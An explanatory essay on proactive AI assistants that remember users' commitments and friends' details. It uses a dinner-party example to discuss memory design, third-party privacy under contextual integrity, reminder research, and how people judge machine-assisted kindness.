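# AI assistants that remember people's commitments to others: what they can do, what they must know, and who controls them

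## What such an assistant does and what it has to know

An always-on assistant is an AI system that keeps working between conversations, watches sources such as a person's email and calendar, and can speak or act without being asked. It can keep track of what its user owes other people. This includes commitments, which are things the user has told someone they will do or regularly does for them, whether or not anyone wrote them down. It also includes facts about friends that a considerate person would remember. Such assistants became mass products in autumn 2026, when Meta launched Muse on 8 September and OpenAI launched dots on 29 September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises this use with the example of a dinner party, for which Muse takes friends' dietary restrictions into account before sending the invitations.

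The user wants help from the assistant's memory, which is whatever the assistant stores or infers about people and carries into later conversations. The friends have a different interest because they are third parties. Their information is in the memory, but they don't use the assistant, and most never agreed to this use of their information.

### A dinner for six

Suppose a host has six people coming to dinner on Saturday. One guest has a peanut allergy, another keeps a religious diet, and a third lost her father last month. The host has promised to finally return a fourth guest's book. The host also drives a neighbour to a clinic every second Thursday and has to remember that in the same week as the dinner.

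| Fact | Where the assistant could get it | Whose information it is | How sensitive | How soon it goes stale | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut allergy | The host says so; an email or message about an earlier meal; speech at the table | The guest's | High (health) | Over years, if at all | An allergic reaction, possibly a hospital |
| Religious diet | The host says so; the guest's reply to the invitation; inference from a name or a festival in the calendar | The guest's, and by implication the family's | High (belief) | Slowly, though fasts and feast days change it within the year | A guest who can't eat; a wrong guess from a surname is an insult of its own |
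| Bereavement | A message; a funeral in the calendar; speech | The guest's and her family's | High, socially more than legally | The fact never does; the right response changes within weeks | A cheerful question about the dead man, or a clumsy mention of him |
| Promised book | A message; speech; the host says so | The host's and the guest's | Low, unless the title gives something away | The moment the host hands it over | Mild embarrassment; nagging, if the book is already back |
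| Clinic drive | The calendar; messages; inference from location | The neighbour's as much as the host's | Medium alone, high as a pattern | Any fortnight: appointments move and treatments end | The neighbour misses treatment |

The legal categories of sensitive data don't always match what people consider sensitive. *What is special category data?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists health and religious belief among the kinds of data that get extra legal protection. Grief is not on the list, though many people would rather a stranger knew about their allergy than about how they are coping with a death.

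Repeated drives to the clinic can reveal more about the neighbour's health than a single drive. The ICO says a single GP or hospital appointment reveals nothing about a person's health, since it may be a check-up, but a list of appointments at an osteopath's clinic can reveal something. Drives to the same clinic every second Thursday create a similar list in the host's calendar, where the neighbour can neither see nor delete it. Information about food can also be revealing. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Opinion 1/15* (2017), on a plan to send airline booking records to Canada, noted that the records taken as a whole may reveal passengers' dietary habits, health and relationships.

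Almost every row of the table concerns more than one person. Hussain, Vincent and colleagues (2026) study this as interdependent privacy in *IDP-Bench*. Calendar entries, contact lists and group chats each involve several people, and whoever shares them decides for everyone. They tested eight open models from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Six recognised, more than 90% of the time, that data had several owners. The models did worse at naming the other people affected, with seven scoring below 74%.

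### From a message to a reminder

To be useful to the host, an assistant has to complete six steps: capture, extraction, storage, retrieval, the decision to speak, and action. Surveys divide the process a little differently. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) describes a loop of extraction, updating, retrieval and use, and *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes formation, evolution and retrieval. Those schemes suit a chatbot, which answers when someone types. A proactive assistant, one that makes suggestions or takes steps the user did not request, also has to decide whether to speak.

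Capture is how the assistant takes in raw information. The host may type that a guest can't eat peanuts, or the assistant may find this in an email or a chat, or pick it up through a microphone. Unless the host tells the assistant directly, the host has to give it permission, which is the right to read a source or take a kind of action. New America's policy brief *AI Agents and Memory* criticises the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to other services, because systems that use it tend to offer sweeping access or none. A host who wants help finding a promise about a book may therefore have to give the assistant access to a whole mailbox.

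Extraction turns the raw material into a statement short enough to keep. If a guest replies "lovely, and remember I'm the one you nearly killed with the satay", the model has to record something like "this guest has a severe peanut allergy". Users rarely ask for this step. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) collected 2,050 memories from 80 users and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them unprompted.

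Storing a new item is harder than it sounds because the system has to reconcile it with what is already stored. In *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), the system must add each item as a new entry, merge it with an old one, revise the old one, or discard the item. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, measured failures at this step. They filled a store with facts about people and projects, most of which changed between one and four times, and then inspected what the system gave the language model before it generated a response. In one version, each fact was labeled by person and topic, and a new value retired the old value under the same label. None of 1,200 requests to this version retrieved an outdated value. When the store ignored the labels, 70.3% of requests did, usually along with the current value.

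That 70.3% comes from a test that deliberately revises four facts in five, which is more change than most circles of friends produce. When Deng and Sinchaisri reweighted the results so that 70% of facts never changed, labels still raised the share of requests served with the right value and no wrong one from 60% to 88%. But the labels are hard to assign. On a public collection of long chat histories, with no list of topics supplied in advance, the models they tried matched at most 6.2% of revisions to the facts being revised.

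Some changes never get announced. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The second remark doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant's next commuting suggestion should leave out the bike. In the host's case, the neighbour might write that her daughter is moving in and has a car. The best system in the paper's main comparison, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right across the paper's 400 scenarios of this kind. Stronger models have come out since May 2026, so that score probably understates what assistants can do now.

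Retrieval picks the stored facts that are relevant to the present moment. It can retrieve a fact about the wrong person when two people share a first name, for example if the allergic guest and another guest are both called Anna. In the labelled version of Deng and Sinchaisri's store, 145 requests still brought up a fact about the wrong person, all of them among the 223 requests where a first name matched more than one person. In 94 of the 145, the right fact ranked first and the namesake's appeared further down, so checking only the top result would have missed the error.

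They also count lateness as an error and measure it in milliseconds, because a fact that arrives after the model has begun processing its prompt can't affect the answer. A dinner allows more time, but even a correct reminder about an allergy is nearly useless if it arrives on Saturday evening, when the satay is already on the stove.

An assistant that follows a conversation should stay quiet most of the time. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, Talukder and Haque (2026) studied systems that may offer the user a hint of one to three words during a conversation. Of 28,058 pauses in their test dialogues, about 12% called for a hint. Of the hints their two-model baseline gave, 24% exactly matched the reference answer (a strict lower bound on usefulness, since a near-synonym counts as wrong). They point out that a false alarm interrupts the conversation for nothing, while a miss leaves the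 user no worse off than without the system.

The claim about misses holds only for users who do not rely on the system. A host who stopped memorizing guests' allergies because the assistant keeps a list is worse off after a miss than someone who never had an assistant.

*When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) traces the idea of weighing the value of acting against the disruption of interrupting to Eric Horvitz in 1999, and adds that in a group an interruption takes several people's attention at once. A spoken reminder can also reveal something private. If a kitchen speaker reminds the host at dinner to be gentle with a guest whose father died, everyone at the table hears about the death. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) reviews research that found that how much people welcome a prompt varies with its timing, what they are doing, who else is there, and how much initiative they like a machine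 to take, so no single threshold for interrupting will suit everyone.

Action is whatever follows, from a line on a phone screen to a paid order with a caterer.

### Reminding, drafting and acting

In that last step, the assistant can do a little or a lot. It can remind the host on Wednesday night about Thursday's drive and leave the driving to the host. It can draft the note to the guest who lost her father and leave it for the host to change, send or delete. It can also act for the host by sending the invitations or placing the order.

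The most important difference is who catches a mistake. If a note such as "Anna: no peanuts" is wrong, a host who reads it and knows which Anna it means will correct it immediately. If the mistake is in a draft, the host has to read the draft carefully to catch it. If the assistant orders the food, Anna may be the first to notice.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes a finer division, with five levels named after the user's role, from operator to observer. At the approver level, near the top, the agent consults the user when it fails, meets a high risk or needs consent for something consequential. The framework lists keeping users from drifting into meaningless approvals as an open problem at this level. Such approvals blur the line between drafting and acting. A condolence note with a large send button under it is formally a draft, but a host who sends it without reading it has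 let the assistant act.

### Where the allergy may go

The allergy has to travel beyond the host or the dinner fails, so a rule of secrecy is no use. Nor does it help to reason that the guest told someone and the fact is therefore public. Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech offers a better test in her theory of contextual integrity, on which privacy holds when information flows as the setting in which people shared it leads them to expect. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow by five parameters:

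- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, whom the information is about
- the type of information
- the terms on which it passes, which she calls the transmission principle ("in confidence", "with consent" and "required by law" are examples)

She wants a value for all five, because a description that omits one is ambiguous.

In the dinner case, the host is the sender, the caterer is the recipient, the guest is the subject, and the type of information is a food allergy. The guest mentioned the allergy on the terms that it would be used to feed her safely, and people expect guests, hosts and cooks to share such a fact for that purpose. If the host told the guest's employer instead, the sender, subject and type would stay the same, and the fact would be no more secret than before. But the flow would break the terms, because people don't tell friends about an allergy to inform their employers.

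Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, turn the theory into a procedure. One identifies the setting, describes the flow of information, finds the norms that apply and compares the flow with them. A flow that conforms needs no further argument, but one that breaks a norm, or that no norm covers, has to be evaluated by who gains and loses, by moral and political values, and by what the setting is for. Nissenbaum illustrates the last of these with medicine, where patients who fear leaks lie to their doctors or stay away. The same is plausibly true of hospitality, where guests who suspect that a host's software passes things on would tell the host less and get meals that suit them less well.

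The company that runs the assistant is also a recipient, since it receives the information about the allergy as soon as the host types it in. Guests and hosts had no settled expectations about that, so no norm seems to cover it. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States, who judged the same disclosure by opposite standards depending on whether they pictured a non-judging listener or a company holding data. Memory also made something a person said for one task lasting and available everywhere, so a diagnosis mentioned in a question about medication could reappear when the assistant helped plan a dinner. Those participants were at least deciding about their own information, whereas the guest with the allergy does not get to decide.

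Two difficulties remain in applying the theory to assistants. First, the original five parameters don't clearly distinguish between a company that keeps a record of the allergy to warn the host and one that keeps it to choose advertisements. Nissenbaum reports a colleague's proposal to add a sixth parameter, the recipient's use of the information, and says she is increasingly persuaded by it. Second, she asks whether norms that govern a piece of data are enough to govern what someone can infer from it. The host's assistant, for example, could infer that the neighbour is ill although nobody told it so. New America describes an agent that infers a user's health from a calendar entry and passes the result to an unrelated service.

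### How much data the dinner takes

Written out, a record that would carry the host through the week is short:

- Saturday, 7 pm, six guests.
- Guest 1: no peanuts, not even traces.
- Guest 2: no pork, no wine in the sauce.
- Guest 3: father died last month; ring her before Saturday.
- Guest 4: give back his book.
- Every second Thursday, 9:15: pick up the neighbour.

That is fewer than fifty words, compared with a mailbox, a calendar and years of chats. It leaves out the clinic and the name of the religion, because the reminder works without them. Taheri and colleagues found that their interviewees did this habitually, disclosing "by need rather than by name". For example, they would ask for wheelchair-accessible date ideas and mention diagnoses mainly in medical questions. The details that remain can still be revealing, since avoiding pork and wine narrows down a person's religion a good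 deal.

Some experiments support keeping small records. The user profiles in Talukder and Haque's tests held 12 facts on average. Removing the profile cut the share of exactly right hints by 24.7 percentage points, while using a larger model did not raise that share. But the profiles came ready-made with partly synthetic dialogues, so we learn little from the result about how to choose the facts. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, searched for the least personal detail that chatbot prompts could contain without spoiling the answer. For GPT-5, they could remove 85.7% of the details in open-ended prompts and make another 8.6% less specific. They replaced the removed details with placeholders and restored the originals afterwards, which works better for a name than for an allergy, since the model may need to know about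 the allergy to answer well. Models asked to predict which details were dispensable tended to keep too much, so an assistant that decides for itself what to record will probably collect more than it needs.

Keeping the record short leaves fewer entries that can go out of date or be linked to the wrong Anna (see the last two columns of the table). This is a better argument for brevity than contextual integrity, which does not by itself require a short record. Nissenbaum rejects equating privacy with data minimisation and asks only whether a flow of information is appropriate.

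Keeping too little can also cause harm. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, imagine a user who told an agent to forget a peanut allergy, later asked it to order lunch, and ended up in hospital. They also doubt that asking users before storing each memory would work, since tired users might default to sharing everything, as many do with cookie notices. The table suggests treating the rows separately, because any single expiry period would be wrong for most memories. The allergy is worth keeping for years, the book entry should be deleted when the book changes hands, and the Thursday time needs confirming every two weeks.

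Some tasks need more than the list. If the host has forgotten about the book, the only record of the promise is a message from March, and the assistant has to read many unrelated messages to find it. It could keep one line and discard the rest, but it would still need permission to read them all. To notice that the neighbour no longer needs a lift, it has to keep watching, because the news may arrive anywhere. To write a condolence note that sounds like the host, it needs samples of the host's writing and some knowledge of the friendship.

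An assistant needs to know the most when it acts for the user. To order from the caterer, it needs an address, an account, a way to pay and knowledge of how the host likes such things done. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, built a test in which an agent serves the same user over 25 sessions of daily life and work. Of the 360 tasks that involve doing something, 303 require both facts about the user and know-how from earlier sessions. Claude Code, a commercial agent, completed 20.6% of sessions with its own memory, while the researchers' purpose-trained memory system completed 40.8%. Having more text in context was not enough to match perfect memory. On tasks that required operating other software, a long-context baseline succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 84% for an oracle condition that stands in for perfect memory.

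## Experiments on whether reminders help people do what they intended

Prospective memory is the ability to remember to do an intended thing at the right moment, such as ringing a guest before Saturday, rather than to recall something from the past, such as her father's death. An always-on assistant's help with commitments would mostly go to supporting prospective memory, which often fails. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) cites diary studies in which forgotten intentions made up 50–70% of everyday memory failures, and forgotten facts, names and the like made up the rest.

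### How intentions get lost

Sometimes nothing prompts the person at the right time. *High Social Motivation Can Promote Time-Based Prospective Memory Performance* distinguishes event-based tasks, which have a cue in the surroundings, from time-based tasks, which have only the clock. The host's promise to return a book is event-based, since the friend's arrival on Saturday is a good cue. The clinic drive is time-based, since nothing in the host's kitchen at 9:15 on a Thursday is a reminder that a neighbour is waiting for a lift.

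People can also forget what they intended to do because they are absorbed in something else. *How important is importance for prospective memory?* describes an experiment by the psychologist Lia Kvavilashvili, whose participants had to remember to hang up a telephone receiver after an interval. Those who spent the interval on something interesting were much more likely to forget. But Kvavilashvili had told half the participants that the experimenter was expecting an important call, and very few of them forgot, whatever they did during the interval. People may therefore remember commitments to others better than most laboratory tasks, which would leave less room for an assistant to help.

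That advantage seems easy to lose. In *Effects of Material and Non-Material Rewards on Remembering to Do Things* (Brandimonte and Ferrante, 2015), participants offered one euro for remembering to do something for another person remembered worse than those offered nothing. Promising participants that their good deed would be made public also made them remember worse. On this evidence, an assistant that awarded points for thoughtfulness would be a bad idea.

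A reminder app can't remind its user of a promise they never entered. In *AppReminders*, Jamieson, McClelland and colleagues (2023) piloted a partial remedy with people who had brain injuries. Their app asks users, unprompted, whether they need to set any reminders. An assistant with access to messages could go further and find the promise there, which is its main advantage over a phone alarm.

Intentions can fail for reasons other than forgetting. Gilbert and colleagues list lack of opportunity, lack of motivation and changed priorities, and a reminder does little about any of them.

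### Reminders in the laboratory

Psychologists call the use of diaries, alarms and well-placed objects "intention offloading", because the person moves the intention from their head into their surroundings. For a long time they mostly kept such aids out of their experiments because they thought the aids hid how memory worked. Sam Gilbert of University College London designed a task that allows them. Participants drag ten numbered circles to the bottom of a box on the screen, in order, with an exception such as "drag number 3 to the top instead". They can either hold the exception in mind or immediately move circle 3 next to the top edge, so that its odd position reminds them when its turn comes, as someone might leave a borrowed book by the front door.

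*Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment* (Gilbert, 2014) reports four online experiments of this kind with 1,196 people. Setting reminders improved performance, and people set more of them when they had three exceptions to remember instead of one, or when arithmetic questions interrupted them. The delays lasted only seconds, so the results may not apply to daily life. Gilbert also promised participants small bonuses for visiting a web link two, five and seven days later. Scores on the circle task only weakly predicted who remembered to do this, but they were better predictors than more traditional tests of prospective memory.

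In a later, harder version of the task, participants forgot about 45% of the exceptions when they relied on their own memory and about 5% when they used reminders.

That version also measured whether people use reminders sensibly. On each trial, they chose between earning ten points for every exception they remembered unaided and fewer points for each one with reminders. Someone who remembers 55% unaided and everything with reminders would average 5.5 points per exception without them, so they should turn down reminders at five points and accept them at six. Across several experiments, people accepted reminders more often than would have earned them the most points.

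Gilbert and colleagues trace the bias toward using reminders to three causes. People underestimate their memory. They dislike mental effort, and paying them for performance reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. They also tend to stick with whichever method they used before. In one experiment, by contrast, people aged 65 to 84 overestimated their memory, and they still did worse than younger participants when both groups could set reminders.

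Participants in these experiments lose a few points for each unnecessary reminder. Setting a reminder with an always-on assistant takes almost no effort, so people who already set too many will probably set more. The extra reminders interrupt them more often and require the assistant to keep more facts about their friends.

A detail in the review suggests that a reminder may work better if it mentions the moment for acting, not only the action. For example, "When he takes his coat off, give him the book" may work better than "return book".

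### Trials in daily life

Medical appointments provide the clearest evidence outside the laboratory. *Mobile phone messaging reminders for attendance at healthcare appointments* (2013), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, covers eight randomised trials with 6,615 participants. Attendance was 67.8% without a reminder, 78.6% with a text message and 80.3% with a phone call. A clinic therefore has to text about nine patients for one more to attend. When the reviewers combined the seven trials that compared texts with no reminder, texts raised attendance by a factor of 1.14 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.26). They rated this evidence as moderate in quality, and their searches ended in August 2012. None of the trials reported in detail on harms such as loss of privacy.

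Trials with people who have memory problems are harder to interpret. Michael Scullin of Baylor University led *Using smartphone technology to improve prospective memory functioning* (2021), a four-week randomised trial with 52 older adults who had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. In a structured interview afterwards, participants reported an improvement of 1.75 standard deviations, which is very large for a behavioural treatment. But both groups received a phone aid, either a reminder app or a voice recorder. There was no untreated group, so the improvement could partly reflect the researchers' attention or participants' expectation of getting better. Participants managed 51.7% of the tasks the researchers set, such as ringing the laboratory on particular days. It is also unclear which aid works better, because the reminder app did better in the first week and the voice recorder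 did better in the fourth.

*Effects of the Digital App "Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology"* (Ghani, Thant and colleagues, July 2026) reports a much larger trial, which followed 1,078 people with mild cognitive impairment in Spain and Sweden for 18 months. Half received a tablet app with reminders for medicines and appointments, on top of their usual care. Counts of leftover pills at 18 months showed that 47% of the app group were taking two regular medicines as prescribed, compared with 39% of the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain (P=.12). Caregivers' burden didn't change significantly either. Quality of life was 0.75 points higher in the app group on a scale from 13 to 52, but the researchers' originally planned test for this outcome found no significant difference.

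Low use limited how much the app could help participants. About 40% dropped out, and half of the users whose activity the researchers analysed opened the app at most 125 times in the first year, about once every three days.

The benefit understandably shrinks outside the laboratory. In Gilbert's task, the reminder always appears in the right place, the participant is already sitting there, and forgetting is the only obstacle. Someone with a pill box may see the alert but skip the pill because they dislike its side effects.

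The timing of the cue still matters a lot. *Google Calendar*, a case study of a man with severe memory problems, describes an earlier crossover trial in which 12 people with brain injuries used both a paper diary and Google Calendar. Both helped, but the calendar helped more, and participants singled out its timed alerts, whereas a diary only works if someone looks at it.

### Assistants built on language models

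As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have measured whether people who use a language-model assistant keep more of their promises to friends or family. The existing studies measure things that come before a kept promise.

Some studies concern how reminders are set up. In *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* (2026), people described smart-home reminders to a language model in everyday words, and the system had to turn each description into working code. It succeeded for 45.5% of 233 reminders in one study and 76.7% of 60 in another. *Co‐creating CUE‐D* (Dove, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model voice assistant for people with dementia. The assistant was still being designed, and 20 participants and their carers were due to test how easy it was to use.

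The closest study to a trial of a home assistant used scripted prompts. In *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program*, Yiannis, Macpherson and colleagues (2026) gave Amazon Alexa displays to 15 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment and compared them over 12 weeks with 15 people who received usual care and information by email. The people given displays set goals, which could include keeping up relationships as well as taking medicine and remembering appointments. Nine of the 15 reported meeting their goals, but the control group had set none, so we can't tell how many would have met them anyway. The groups differed significantly on only one of the outcomes compared, the use of memory strategies, and that difference was barely significant (P=.049).

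*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the model itself has something like prospective memory. In each of its 1,265 tasks, the user mentions a fact in passing, talks about other things, and then says something that makes the fact matter. For example, a user puts a cello in the boot of a taxi and much later writes "I've arrived". The model should bring up the cello without being asked. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models, gave the needed reminder in 98% of the straightforward cases at the highest reasoning setting tested. It got only 44% of cases right when the conversation had already dealt with the problem and the model should have said nothing about it. An assistant that made this mistake would remind the host to return the friend's book after the host had already returned it.

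Zhang and colleagues also found that adding a memory system can worsen performance. GPT-4.1 scored 60% when given the whole conversation and 52% when it had to search for relevant earlier turns. Search of this kind looks for similar wording or meaning, but in three of the five categories of task, over 94% of the facts shared no content words with the remark that made them relevant, as when someone orders satay without mentioning peanuts. A design that always gave the model the most important facts scored 62%, slightly better than giving it the whole conversation.

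Two newer systems address the same problem. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent store intentions separately from facts and decide first whether a cue has appeared, then whether to act on it. *ProMemAgent* (2026) instructs its model to speak only if an earlier moment calls for action, the user can act now and nobody has dealt with it yet. These are reasonable designs, and better models will probably make them work well. Both papers include benchmark tests, but a benchmark can't measure whether the host makes the call.

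### What happens to the host's own memory

If the reminders work, the host might learn less about the guests. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, tested this kind of loss in three experiments with 172 participants each. People copied an arrangement of pictures from one window to another, and could see only one window at a time. They could memorise a lot at each look or keep going back. The researchers discouraged half of them from going back by making the original take two seconds to reappear.

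In the first experiment, which used 12 pictures, people without the delay looked at the original 3.6 times per arrangement, compared with 2.3 times for the others. Excluding waiting time, they also finished faster, in 49 seconds rather than 55. In a surprise memory test afterwards, people who had faced the delay put 7.1 of the 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 5.9 for those who had looked back freely.

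The other two experiments varied whether people knew about the memory test. People who knew looked back at the original less and remembered more, though easy access to it still hurt their memory. In the third experiment, the researchers forced some participants to rely on the original as much as possible. Those who also knew about the test avoided almost all of the memory loss. So a host who keeps a list of guests' diets can still learn them, but probably has to make a deliberate effort.

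The participants were copying pictures of household objects, so these results don't measure caring. The memory result could still support a worry about friendship, because part of caring about someone is having them on one's mind, and a host who never needs to keep the guest's bereavement in mind may think about the guest less. That doesn't seem plausible to me as a general law or as a reason to avoid lists, since people also write down what they care about most.

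Gilbert and colleagues report an experiment in which participants were much more likely to set reminders for intentions that carried a larger reward, which left their own memory free for the less valuable ones. If the reminders are lost, the person may remember only the less valuable intentions. For example, a host whose phone dies on Saturday afternoon may remember the book but forget the peanuts, which matter more.

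People have also long feared that memory itself weakens from disuse. Gilbert and colleagues think this is overstated, and one of their experiments found that using reminders didn't affect unaided memory soon afterwards. But that experiment, like the evidence they criticise, covers only short-term effects, and nobody has followed people through years of relying on an assistant.

### Who does the remembering now

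In many households, one person already acts as the assistant. For *The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor* (2019), the sociologist Allison Daminger interviewed both members of 35 couples, and participants logged every decision they made outside work for 24 hours. The paper divides the mental work of running a household into four parts: anticipating a need, identifying ways to meet it, deciding among them and monitoring the result. Behavioral Scientist's *How Couples Share "Cognitive Labor" and Why it Matters* gives examples such as watching the toilet paper supply, remembering when the car needed an oil change and reminding a partner whose turn it was to drive the carpool.

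According to The Society Pages, Daminger found this work in nine areas, including social relationships. Women did more of the anticipating and monitoring, while couples shared the decision-making. The couples were married, middle- or upper-middle-class, mostly heterosexual parents of young children around Boston, so the exact division may differ elsewhere. But Weeks and Ruppanner (2024) cite several later studies in which women also do more of this work. They also note that fathers' share of physical housework and childcare has risen in many countries.

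An assistant could plausibly take over some of the anticipating, such as noticing that a birthday is a week away, and much of the search for options. It is less likely to take over the monitoring. Someone has to connect the accounts, correct entries about the wrong person and check whether the invitations went out, and this will most likely be the person who already keeps track of everything. In the Alexa trial, a psychologist helped choose the goals and researchers entered the prompts. In *SmartPrompt Reminder Application Improves Everyday Task Completion and Reduces Inefficient Behaviors* (Hackett, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), caregivers learned to configure a reminder app themselves, with only 15 minutes of training.

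Neither the Alexa trial nor the large tablet trial found a significant change in caregivers' burden. Looking after someone with dementia is different from running a home with a toddler, so this is weak evidence about couples. The effect on a couple probably depends a lot on who gets the reminder. If the assistant tells a woman that it's her partner's turn to drive, she still has to tell him, which she wouldn't have to do if it reminded him directly.

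### From appointments to friends

Appointments suit reminders unusually well. Someone else has set the time, the task is well defined, and it is clear afterwards whether the person turned up. A casual promise such as "We must have you over" has no date and no agreed test of whether the speaker has kept it.

People also break promises for reasons other than forgetting. Kanngiesser and Woike ran field experiments with 406 German students at a cafeteria. Of those who promised to pay back at least half of a €4 sum, 63% did, compared with 22% of a control group who simply chose whether to return money. Some of the 37% who broke their promise may have forgotten, but breaking it also let them keep the money, and a reminder wouldn't have removed that incentive.

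*Only Because I Love You* (Peetz and Kammrath, 2011) found that people with warmer feelings for their partner promised more but were no better at keeping their promises. Conscientiousness and similar skills predicted who kept them. Participants followed through more when the researchers had them plan how to carry out their promises. This is the best reason to think an assistant could help with vague commitments, since it could ask someone who has said "we must have you over" to pick a date while they still mean it. It could also make promising feel so easy that people promise more than they have time to do.

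Reminders improved follow-through by about 40 percentage points in Gilbert's laboratory and by 11 for medical appointments, but produced no clear gain for pills in the tablet trial. The lower end of that range is the safer guess for social commitments. The clinic drive is the most like an appointment, but the host probably already remembers it more than 68% of the time because the neighbour is counting on the lift, so a reminder has less room to help. The book needs only a prompt at the door. A reminder on Thursday can get the host to phone the guest who lost her father, but the host still has to work out what to say and how often to ring in the months afterwards. No reminder trial has tested anything like that.

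## Experiments on how people judge kindness that a machine helped with

Suppose a reminder on Thursday gets the host to call the guest who lost her father. The call comforts her partly because it shows that the host was thinking of her. If she later learns that a phone prompted it, the call may mean less to her, even though the reminder didn't change what the host said. Similarly, a birthday greeting matters mainly because it shows that someone remembered the date, since people already know when their own birthday is.

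One objection to these assistants is that people can't delegate thoughtfulness. It combines two claims. One is that a kind act is weaker evidence of caring if software prompted it or wrote the message. The other is that people owe each other some kindnesses in person, so a machine's help leaves that duty unmet even if nobody finds out. Experiments can test what recipients infer from a message and show what people expect of their friends, but they can't settle what friends owe each other.

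### Apps that prompted affection

The objection predates chatbots. In January 2014 the programmer Greg Knauss released Romantimatic, an iPhone app that reminded people about twice a week to send their partner a loving message and supplied about two dozen ready-made ones. The philosopher Evan Selinger of the Rochester Institute of Technology thought it morally suspect. In *The Outsourced Lover* (Selinger, 2014), he emphasized the app's only "pro-tip", which advised users not to mention the app to their partner. The advice also seemed inconsistent with one of the ready-made messages: "My phone told me I should tell you that I love you."

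According to *Love's Labor Outsourced*, a post about Selinger's article on the blog The Frailest Thing, he accepted some of this help as "social training wheels" but distinguished it from handing over moral and emotional responsibility. He also correctly suspected that more ambitious outsourcing would follow, as an assistant can now write and send a condolence note.

BroApp went further than Romantimatic by sending men's affectionate texts for them, so that the men could spend more time with their male friends. Selinger called this deceptive because people in romantic relationships commit to being sincere. He also argued that some messages are valuable because the sender is thinking of the other person at that moment.

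Not every automated message is deceptive. Someone who writes three loving texts on Sunday and schedules them for the week can mean all three. Still, a partner who gets one on Wednesday will probably assume the sender was thinking of them on Wednesday. It's unclear how much this matters, since people also say "love you too" at the end of phone calls without much thought, and few partners feel cheated by it.

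Knauss (2014) replied that he had written the app for people like himself, who sit down at a keyboard and lose the whole day. He argued that putting an anniversary on a calendar doesn't mean you don't care: "It means you want to remember it." When critics called the app a crutch, he agreed and said crutches help people who have trouble walking.

Few people used the app. Knauss (2017) reported that it earned him $134 in 2016, from which he paid Apple's $99 annual fee. He then made it free, with advertisements that disappeared for a week if the user had sent four messages the week before. He meant this partly as a joke, but it gave users a reason to text their partners that had nothing to do with affection.

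In *The Quantified Relationship* (2018), the best-known philosophical defence of such technology, Danaher, Nyholm and Earp considered a wider range of apps, which track relationships, turn them into games or let partners watch each other. One of these, Kouply, awarded points for romantic gestures and ranked couples on a leaderboard. The philosophers listed eight objections, set privacy aside because others had covered it, found none of the other seven decisive, and recommended "cautious openness".

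One of the seven objections is that keeping count turns love into a trade, which would strip romantic gestures of their meaning. Danaher and colleagues answer that a gesture's meaning isn't fixed, because couples develop private languages and people can change what a practice signifies if it does enough good. They add that informal give-and-take often favours the more powerful partner, usually the man, so a record can make a relationship fairer. Their example is Bethany Soule and Daniel Reeves, a couple who bid against each other for chores. Whoever asks for less money does the chore and gets paid that amount, and both consider this fair.

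Such meanings do change, and hardly anyone now minds that their friends' phones store their number. Soule and Reeves both agreed to their system, but the bereaved guest never agreed that a note drafted by software counts as sympathy, and the month after her father's death would be a bad time to ask her to.

### Kindnesses that people owe in person

In *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, Battisti (2025) develops the claim about duty. He imagines Jamie quarrelling by text with a partner, Kia. Jamie pastes the messages into ChatGPT and sends back its replies, which express what Jamie means better than Jamie could and end the quarrel. Battisti asks why many people feel that Jamie did something wrong.

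He considers three explanations and finds each incomplete. Jamie may have hidden the help, but Kia might still have been unhappy if Jamie had been open about it. Jamie may have made little effort, but so do people who are naturally good at apologising, and nobody blames them. It may look as if Jamie doesn't care much about the relationship, but someone who is bad with words might turn to ChatGPT because they care a lot.

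Battisti's explanation is that some acts have to be authentic in the eyes of the other person. For the apology to be authentic, Jamie has to do the thinking and feeling that produce it, and it has to fit the character that Kia has come to know. Similarly, someone whose partner's sister has died can't pay a psychologist to do the consoling, even if the psychologist is better at it. Other duties only require a result, so someone who has promised to mow the lawn can pay a gardener to do it. Battisti has no objection to using ChatGPT to plan a household's weekly tasks.

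The distinction is useful, but the standard seems too strict for single messages. Many people send condolence cards with a printed verse and add only a signature. They did none of the thinking behind the verse, yet few mourners feel wronged. Battisti allows people to reuse familiar ideas if these come out of a personal process. This might include choosing a card with care, but then it might also include choosing carefully among three drafts by an assistant.

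The duty to console more plausibly concerns how a friend behaves over several months, and who wrote any one note is a small part of that. A friend who sends a note an assistant drafted and then visits every week has done better than one who writes a beautiful letter and then loses touch.

### What people think of a friend who had help

Wei, Kang and Liu, in *What if I Use Help for This?* (2023), studied which kindnesses people mind a friend getting help with. Each of their 114 American participants rated three of 25 things a close friend might do, such as writing a birthday card or recommending a film. Participants said how much it would bother them, and how inappropriate it would be, if the friend got help from an AI system or from strangers on a site such as Reddit.

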